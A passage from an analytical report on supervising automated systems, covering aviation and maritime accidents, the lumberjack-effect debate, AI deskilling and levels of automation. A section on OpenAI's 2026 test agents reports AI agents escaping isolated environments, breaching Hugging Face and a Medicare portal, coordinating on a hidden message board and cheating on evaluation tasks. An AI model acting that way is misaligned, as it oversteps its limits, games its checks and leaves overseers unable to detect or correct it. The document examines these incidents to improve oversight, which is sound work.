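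The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also criticised Uber, which rarely reviewed its recordings of operators at work and had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one several months earlier. The company had turned off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was therefore the main protection against faults in software still being tested.

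### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two copilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night over the Atlantic. According to the final report of France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA, 2012), one of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

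The crew noticed the fault at once because the disconnection triggered an alert. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and the aircraft would have stayed safe if the crew had held a suitable nose angle and engine power. But they struggled to understand the situation and control the aircraft. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

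The warnings then added to the confusion. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. As the aircraft slowed further, its computers rejected the very low speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to bring on the danger.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely. The accident is strong evidence that a sudden takeover can overwhelm trained professionals, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

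### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Most experiments on takeover are too small to establish much on their own. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree of automation meant that the machine did more of a task, or handled further stages of it, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

A higher degree of automation (DOA) improved performance while the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

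The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
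| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results behind the averages are mixed. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation, and the other four did not. Rankings also record only the direction of a difference, so a half-second delay counts as much as a half-minute one.

The effect looked much stronger when machines went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for breakdowns was −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors co-wrote both. People may plausibly stay better prepared if they choose the actions themselves, but this correlation is a weak basis for a design rule.

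Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), a commentary, says that researchers have established effects of this kind only in trained operators, and that nobody knows whether they hold for the general public using AI. The public is a new case, but evidence about experienced professionals is also scarce.

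In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, varying how much of the work a computer aid did. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a plant fault rather than an automation failure, since a valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the computer aid kept working. An aid that helps people manage plant faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve, but this is little evidence of how they would respond if the aid itself gave bad advice. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and the handling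 of failures.

The measure of situation awareness was also open to doubt. It asked crews to rate how important various plant readings were, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked the operators directly about losing touch with the process, their answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

The experiment had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real difference. A standard comparison of eight crews under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.2 times as large as its typical variation between crews. A failure to detect any effect is therefore only weak evidence against a smaller one.

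The objection about the valve also points to a strength of the study. Operators have to deal with broken plant as well as broken automation, and a control-room designer wants to know whether an aid makes crews worse at handling broken plant. The study is small, but it is more relevant to this question than most of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning had already expressed doubts about using experimental data to predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown how large the effect is in real work, or whether it exists there at all.

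### Skill loss with AI

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on how experts perform without AI after getting used to it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

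Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of this size, although the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. But the patients were different in the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and so searched less actively when it was off. That change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

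In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. Overseeing an agent takes expertise, critical judgment and awareness of what the agent is doing, and they argue that prolonged use weakens all three: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over a task before they have mastered it may never acquire the expertise to check it.

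They also describe how the decline could feed back into the agents. Developers train AI models partly on people's approval. Tired operators tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on their approvals would produce more of these plans, which are harder to examine critically. This could happen without the developer intending it, wherever approval stands in for careful review. Approval fatigue is therefore a problem for future users as well as the person approving.

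Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

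The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence concerns a different activity, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. It also treats using an agent and overseeing one as nearly the same. A programmer may lose skill because the agent now writes the code, and would lose it just as fast without reviewing anything. Someone who spends the day looking for an agent's errors might even get better at finding them. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow groups of agent users who do different amounts of review and measure how well each group finds errors months later.

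### Practice, rotation, test faults and pauses

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires a realistic one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want people who oversee AI agents to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Practice in manual flying at high altitude would have directly addressed a known gap in the training of Flight 447's copilots.

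Manual practice on live work carries a risk, because the machine usually does the job better. A doctor who switches off the AI to maintain their skills may miss a growth that the AI would have marked. Practising on recorded cases with known answers avoids this risk and shows the doctor what they missed.

Training also can't prepare people for what nobody tells them about. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down. The paper also warns against relying on written procedures, because following the rules can be less safe than departing from them in a situation the rule writers never imagined. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in training operators to follow instructions when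 their purpose in the plant is to think, and she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems.

Rotating operators counteracts the decline in vigilance, as Mackworth's half-hour rests showed, but it conflicts with the need to know the current state of the process. If an operator needs 15 minutes to get a feel for the plant and then watches for only 30, the company pays for 45 minutes of work per half-hour of watching, or 50% more. With two-hour watches the extra cost falls to 12.5%, but most of the decline Mackworth measured had set in by then. Moving people between watching and active tasks on the same machine might be a better compromise, because they would not have to start from nothing each time.

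Inserted test faults are harmless, known errors that a supervisor plants to see whether the operator catches them. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an operator who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The tests also make faults more common, which helps because people are generally better at finding things they come across more often. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding nine test faults per 1,000 actions means that about 1 action in 100 contains something to catch.

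But nine out of ten problems would then be fake, and operators might treat a real one as another test. Bainbridge advised against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling operators about the tests in advance and revealing each one immediately afterwards would reduce that risk.

Test faults are probably most valuable for measuring how often operators catch errors, as the planted dangerous commands did in the experiment with 1,053 testers. A precise measurement takes many tests, because an operator who catches 18 out of 20 faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. It also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking other signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but they warn that employers could turn such monitoring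 into surveillance.

Deliberate pauses make the operator think before the machine continues. The operator might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance in this way. The pauses could also become routine, just as operators fill in a log without reading the numbers they write down. A question about the particular case, such as which files a command will delete, is harder to answer by habit.

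Mitchell and colleagues add that no one who benefits from the approval of an agent's work should be the one to approve it, and that employers should not reward reviewers for volume. These measures don't depend on anyone staying alert. Giving the operator more time doesn't either, and it may be the most useful change for a takeover. A car that slows down as soon as its software can't reliably identify what lies ahead gives an inattentive operator several more seconds to look up, and does less harm if the operator never does.

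## Faults that come to light only through accidents

A takeover begins with a signal, such as the alert to the crew of Flight 447 that the autopilot had disconnected. A silent fault gives no signal, so it becomes known only through its consequences unless a person or another device compares what the machine does with what it is supposed to do.

An unsupervised machine may fail rarely, and some of its faults may do no harm. A lift with a worn brake might stop two centimetres below the floor for a month, and a passenger who complains about the step has reported the fault in time. The danger is that the first consequence anyone notices may be serious.

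The claim that silent faults come to light only through accidents is partly true by definition, since a silent fault is one that nobody would notice before it does harm. The claim also depends on evidence that a machine with a serious fault can look healthy for a long time, even with alarms and people around it. Such a machine can follow a wrong input exactly, or compensate for a growing problem until it no longer can. Its owners may never check whether it does what they intended, and it may act so fast that one error becomes thousands before anyone looks.

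### Following a wrong input exactly

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading, and the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current.

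The autopilot steered by the receiver's position, which stayed on the planned route while the wind pushed the ship west. At 10:25 p.m. the next day, the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles off Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver had chirped for one second when it changed mode, and from then on it showed the letters "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but apparently copied the coordinates for their hourly plots without noticing them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark because its designers, who worked for a different manufacturer, expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks or stop transmitting.

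The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions were both wrong but almost identical, so the alarm did not sound. The hourly plots on the chart did not reveal the error either, because the officers took the coordinates from the same receiver. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, shorter GPS failures, so the crew had some reason to rely on it.

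The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land. It was working and showed the true position when the master had it checked after the grounding. A drift of 17 miles in about 33 hours is roughly half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda the two receivers could differ by up to a mile even when both worked, so an alarm that compared them might have had to wait until they differed by two miles. If the drift was steady, the alarm would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

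The officers also had evidence from outside the ship, but they interpreted it to fit the display. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected the one at the entrance to his traffic lane. It was probably one that marked a wreck 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts then reported red lights and discoloured water ahead, and the second officer did nothing about either.

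The Royal Majesty always had a trained officer on watch, so it was supervised in the ordinary sense. But almost all of the officers' checks used the same data source as the autopilot, so those checks couldn't reveal an error in that source.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also began with a wrong input. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots were supervising the aircraft but did not know that the software existed. Comparing the two sensors could have exposed the error early in the flight, and Boeing later added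 this check.

Indonesia's accident investigators found that the same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. The crew on that flight switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their written report didn't mention this or the stall warning they had received, and the engineers who serviced the aircraft overnight worked on a different problem.

After the crash, Boeing told pilots how to respond if the software activated in error, but left the software in service without repairing it first. On March 10, 2019, the software acted on another false reading and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people.

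### Corrections that hide a growing problem

Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for its effects. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how this affected the crew of a China Airlines 747 in 1985. The outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot steered against the turn until it reached the limit of what it could correct. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

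Another of Norman's examples, a case from 1987, ended better. An aircraft was leaking fuel from one wing while the autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance. The second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another. He mentioned it to the captain, who looked around the cockpit and saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. By then it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

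The crew technically had the information, since anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel earlier. Norman argued that they lacked a colleague who would comment on it. An autopilot can correct more and more without comment. If the captain hands control to the first officer instead, the first officer will probably mention having to make these corrections, and the crew will start looking for the reason.

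Norman blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. He argued that automation was capable enough to take over a task, but not to deal with every abnormality or keep people informed. He thought it should be made either more or less intelligent.

It would help if the autopilot reported when it was correcting more than usual. Suppose a fault requires an extra 2% of the autopilot's maximum correction each minute. The autopilot reaches its limit after 50 minutes, and until then the aircraft flies normally. A message at 20% would reach the crew after 10 minutes and give them 40 minutes to find the cause.

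But putting a person in the autopilot's place, as in Norman's thought experiment, doesn't guarantee feedback. Norman also described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made nearly all the required calls and got no answer, which was usual for this captain. When captains pretended to be incapacitated in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Norman used the crash to show that feedback can fail without automation.

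Each new message would also add to the operator's load. Norman criticised the overuse of alarms and admitted that nobody yet knew how to present continual feedback well. His remedy would not have helped the Royal Majesty either, because the ship's autopilot detected no deviation from course and so was not correcting unusually hard.

### One error, 4 million trades

The Royal Majesty drifted off course for a day and a half before it ran aground. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

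Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function split a large order into smaller ones and kept sending them until the large order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares traded, and nobody retested the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders because the function could no longer detect when the large order had been filled.

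The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute. A clerk who misunderstood an order could have made the same kind of mistake, but a colleague would have noticed before the clerk repeated it 4 million times.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error, naming the old function and the part of the system involved. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read such messages as they arrived. If each had sounded as an alarm, there would have been about 11 every ten minutes, just enough to count as an alarm flood. But one alarm with a clear response would have been enough, because the emails reported the same error.

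Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Another part of its software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the part still sending orders. A simple rule could have stopped the system when it traded more shares than customers had ordered, even if nobody knew about the old function or the missed server.

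Senior employees saw a large volume of positions building up when trading began. Their monitoring tool did not show the limits that applied, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to fix the problem without knowing its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

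### What a clean test record can prove

The SEC noted that retesting the old function in 2005 could have revealed the problem. More testing can help find silent faults, but a clean record is only limited evidence that none remain.

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

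(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

When *n* is large, this is very close to

*p* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If the machine then performs 100,000 actions a day, it could still fail 30 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

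The true rate may be much lower than this limit, or even zero. But someone deciding whether to leave a machine unsupervised needs to know how high the rate could be, and it takes a long accident-free record to rule out a high one.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure during the trials. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. They are especially likely to miss silent faults. An observer relying on the Royal Majesty's position alarm would have counted more than 30 hours of faulty navigation as successful.

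The trials must also resemble later use. Suppose 1% of a machine's later work takes place in conditions that the 10,000 trials never included. The trials then provide no evidence about that 1%, and the machine might fail there every time. The highest overall failure rate consistent with the evidence becomes about 1% + 0.03%, or roughly 1 in 97 instead of 1 in 3,300. Another million trials under the old conditions would barely lower this rate.

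The Royal Majesty's navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, but that record was little evidence of how it would perform during a prolonged loss of the antenna signal. At Knight, seven of the eight servers processed the new orders correctly, so a test on any of those seven would have passed.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Trials of a powerful AI agent can themselves do harm, as trials of Uber's self-driving car did in Tempe. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in environments that should have been isolated from the internet. Agents got out of these environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

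| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation; it later rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
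| July 10–13 | Agents gained access to Hugging Face accounts and then to its internal systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI took about ten days to discover that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, and Hugging Face knew of it first. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for certain credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

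OpenAI allowed outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13.

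The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. Many carried on for days because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

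Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software, had copied the original and received a high reward. The score measured whether the result was correct, but OpenAI also cared how the agent produced it. This is another failure to compare behaviour with intent, and it is particularly harmful because rewarding the agent makes it more likely to do the same again.

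The warnings from May onwards made the problem partly visible. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. As with Knight's emails, the information did not reach anyone who understood its importance and could act on it.

OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgment in hindsight, but if it is correct, OpenAI had a useful check and did not apply it where the agents were most likely to need it.

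OpenAI took longer to discover another incident. On June 18, an agent researching public medical spending gained access to restricted files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a Russian-language news item, reports that OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company informed the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the access. The August date is the least certain of the three.

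Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an Australian inquiry will examine why the government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

If the August account is right, the Medicare case is an exception to the claim that only consequences reveal silent faults. Nobody appears to have noticed any harm, and the fault was found because OpenAI had kept records and later examined them. But it examined them only after the Hugging Face breach, which may have been the reason for looking.

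These incidents show that agents can act outside their limits for days or months without their developer knowing, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, we would need to know how many agents OpenAI ran in similar conditions and how many incidents, if any, remain undiscovered.

### Lifts, airbags and reactor shutdowns

Many machines work well without an operator, and some would work worse with one. Lifts carry passengers with nobody at the controls. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which leaves no time for the driver to approve it. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the US by 2017. In a nuclear reactor, an automatic system stops the chain reaction when certain measurements pass their limits, because waiting for a person to decide could be dangerous.

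These devices have a narrow job. Engineers can list most of the situations a lift will be in, and in nearly all of them it can safely stop. A reactor's shutdown system uses several sensors for the same quantity, so one bad reading does not prevent a shutdown and usually does not cause one. Designers of these devices also have decades of experience with earlier versions used under much the same conditions.

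They are also less unsupervised than they look. Inspectors test lifts, a car checks its airbag circuits when it starts, and technicians regularly test reactor shutdown systems. Suppose a standby device develops silent faults at a rate of *r* per year, and a full test every *T* years finds and repairs them. A fault will begin, on average, halfway between two tests, so the share of time during which the device is broken without anyone knowing is about

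*rT* / 2.

If 1 in 100 devices develops a fault each year and technicians test them monthly, each one will be broken about 1/2,400 of the time on average. With a test every ten years, the figure rises to about 1/20. Technicians therefore need to test the devices regularly, but they don't need to watch them between tests.

A test reveals only the faults it is designed to detect. The electrical checks in cars could not show that the propellant in many airbags made by Takata was deteriorating with heat and humidity. Some of those airbags exploded with too much force and killed people, which is how the fault became known. Manufacturers had to recall about 67 million of the airbags in the United States. Airbags have still saved far more people than they have killed, so a device can be well worth using unsupervised even if it has a fault of this kind.

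Near misses, failures that could have done harm but didn't, can also reveal a fault in time. Let *h* be the share of a fault's failures that do harm, and *k* the chance that people recognise a harmless failure and correct the fault. If each failure is independent, the probability that they correct the fault before it does any harm is

(1 − *h*)*k* / ((1 − *h*)*k* + *h*).

If 1 failure in 10 does harm and people recognise every near miss, they will correct the fault before it does harm in 90% of cases. If they recognise only 1 near miss in 10, this falls to 47%. The fault that caused the Lion Air crash had also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. The crew on that flight survived, but because of an incomplete report, no one recognised the fault.

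Knight had a warning too. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data after an exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight corrected that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A broader response might have prevented a loss some 60 times as large ten months later.

The claim about unsupervised machines is therefore strongest for new machines that work in open conditions with no independent check. A new machine has too short a record to rule out rare failures, and in open conditions even a long record may not apply to the next situation. Without a check that uses separate information, nobody learns of a fault until its effects appear.

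The missing check is probably the most important of these conditions, because the Royal Majesty's GPS and Takata's airbags had both been used successfully for years. A coding agent with broad access to a company's computers meets all three conditions if nobody examines what it has done. Someone who reads its records the next morning may find a fault before it causes an accident, but would be too late to stop the agent from deleting a database overnight.

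## Dividing decisions between operator and machine

A designer can let the machine make some decisions and leave the rest to the operator, as a middle course between requiring approval for every action and checking the records afterwards. The difficulty is choosing which decisions to give the machine.

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising, and what machines do better than people, such as repeating a task exactly. Designers could then give each task to whichever was more capable. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in their textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, write that this sounds good in theory but is difficult in practice. One reason is that many tasks need both a person and a machine. A refinery's computer can calculate when a tower will overflow, but the operator may know that the next unit can't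 take any more liquid.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of vehicles that search for and recover objects underwater. Engineers could not yet build a robot to do the whole job, so the question was how much of it to hand over. Sheridan and Verplank answered with a scale of ten levels, which later researchers usually give in this form:

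| Level | What the computer does |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
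| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The steps between levels are very unequal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options the machine offers, while moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the machine acts, instead of waiting, if the operator says nothing. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in how much the operator finds out about what the machine has done. A coding agent that waits for approval works at level 5. With its approval prompts switched off, it works at about level 7, since it still shows the programmer what it has done.

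### Four stages of one decision

A single level of automation can't describe a machine that takes every measurement itself but never operates a valve. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting.

Suppose that a refinery tower has room for another 60 cubic metres of liquid. Five cubic metres flow in each minute and three flow out. The four stages might work like this:

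1. **Gathering information.** Sensors measure the level and both flows. With little automation, the operator has to call up each reading. With more, the computer brings all three to the front of the display when they start to diverge.
2. **Analysing it.** The operator can do the subtraction, or the computer can work out that the tower is gaining two cubic metres a minute and will be full in half an hour.
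3. **Deciding.** The computer could list the possible responses, such as cutting the feed or opening the outlet further. It could also recommend one or simply choose.
4. **Acting.** Either the operator or the computer moves the valve.

If the operator had half an hour to respond, a designer might automate the first two stages almost completely, have the computer recommend a response and let it move the valve once the operator agrees. If the tower would fill in one minute, waiting for agreement could take the whole minute, so the last two stages would need more automation.

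Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge each automation setting first by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of errors come second. The operator comes first because a machine can be very reliable and still leave its operator unable to cope when it fails.

The stages also depend on one another. If the level sensor is wrong, as it was at Texas City, the calculation and the recommendation will be wrong too. An operator who sees only the recommendation has no reason to refuse it, even with the authority to do so.

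*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared divisions of this kind in a simulated control task with 30 participants. People gained most when the computer carried out the actions for them, but if the automation then failed, they recovered worse than people who had carried out the actions themselves. Performance was worse when the person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

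### Consent and exception

In management by consent, the machine waits for the operator's approval before acting, as at level 5. In management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. The difference matters most when there is little time.

Imagine an aircraft whose computer predicts that it will hit a hillside in eight seconds. Pulling up takes three seconds, which leaves five to decide, but the pilot needs six to look up, understand the warning and respond. Under management by consent, the aircraft hits the hill while the computer waits for an answer, whereas under management by exception the computer pulls up in time.

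Now suppose the computer's map is wrong. There is no hill, and another aircraft is flying just above. Under management by consent, the aircraft does not pull up and everyone is safe. Under management by exception, it pulls up into the other aircraft before the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

In neither case does the pilot's judgment make any difference. The outcome depends on what the machine does if nobody answers, which the designer chose years earlier. Let *q* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *M* the loss from failing to take it when it is right, and *W* the loss from taking it when it is wrong. If no answer can come in time, acting is better when

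*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *W*.

The computer should act on its warnings even if only 2% of them are real, as long as a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. That is usually true of pulling up, since an unnecessary climb normally wastes a few seconds and a crash destroys the aircraft and kills the pilot. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that pulls up automatically at the last moment, and in 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. By contrast, an agent that asks to delete a database and gets no answer should leave the database alone, because waiting until morning delays the work by a few hours, while a wrong deletion could be permanent.

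Consent can also fail when the operator does answer. In an experiment that Olson and Sarter published in 2001, 30 airline pilots flew simulated descents in which the automation proposed actions that conflicted with their goals or instructions. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they had expected.

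Under management by exception, silence counts as agreement, although the operator may have fallen asleep or left the room. Many trains guard against this by braking if the driver doesn't press a pedal or button at intervals. Each press shows that somebody is there, but not that they are paying attention.

### Adaptive automation

An operator may have nothing to do one hour and too much to do the next, so a fixed division of tasks suits some moments better than others. With adaptive automation, the machine takes over tasks when the operator is busy and gives them back when the workload drops.

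Temporarily returning an automated task to people can make them better at monitoring the automation afterward. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier study of complacency, with an automatic system monitoring the engines. All the groups were poor at noticing the system's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

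Taking a task away can also help, if it happens at the right time. Wilson and Russell (2007) recorded brain activity and other bodily signals from people controlling simulated uncrewed aircraft. When a program detected from these signals that a person was overloaded, the simulation became easier to manage. This improved performance more than the same kind of help given at random times, which suggests that the timing mattered. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, include this sort of measurement among the field's current problems. Such measurement is harder in a control room than in a laboratory because few people would want to wear electrodes for a whole shift.

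The rule for switching also has to keep a task from passing repeatedly between the operator and the computer. Suppose the computer takes over a task when the operator's load reaches 80% and returns it when the load falls below 70%. If the task accounts for 20 percentage points, taking it over cuts the load to 60%, so the computer returns it at once. The load goes back to 80% and the computer takes the task again. To prevent this, the threshold for returning the task has to be below 60%. Engineers give alarms a deadband, a gap between the levels that turn them on and off, for the same reason.

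Even a well-designed way of switching control between operator and computer gives the operator one more thing to track. If control can shift without the operator asking, work may go undone because the operator thinks the computer is still doing it when the computer has just handed it back.

### Delegation by plays

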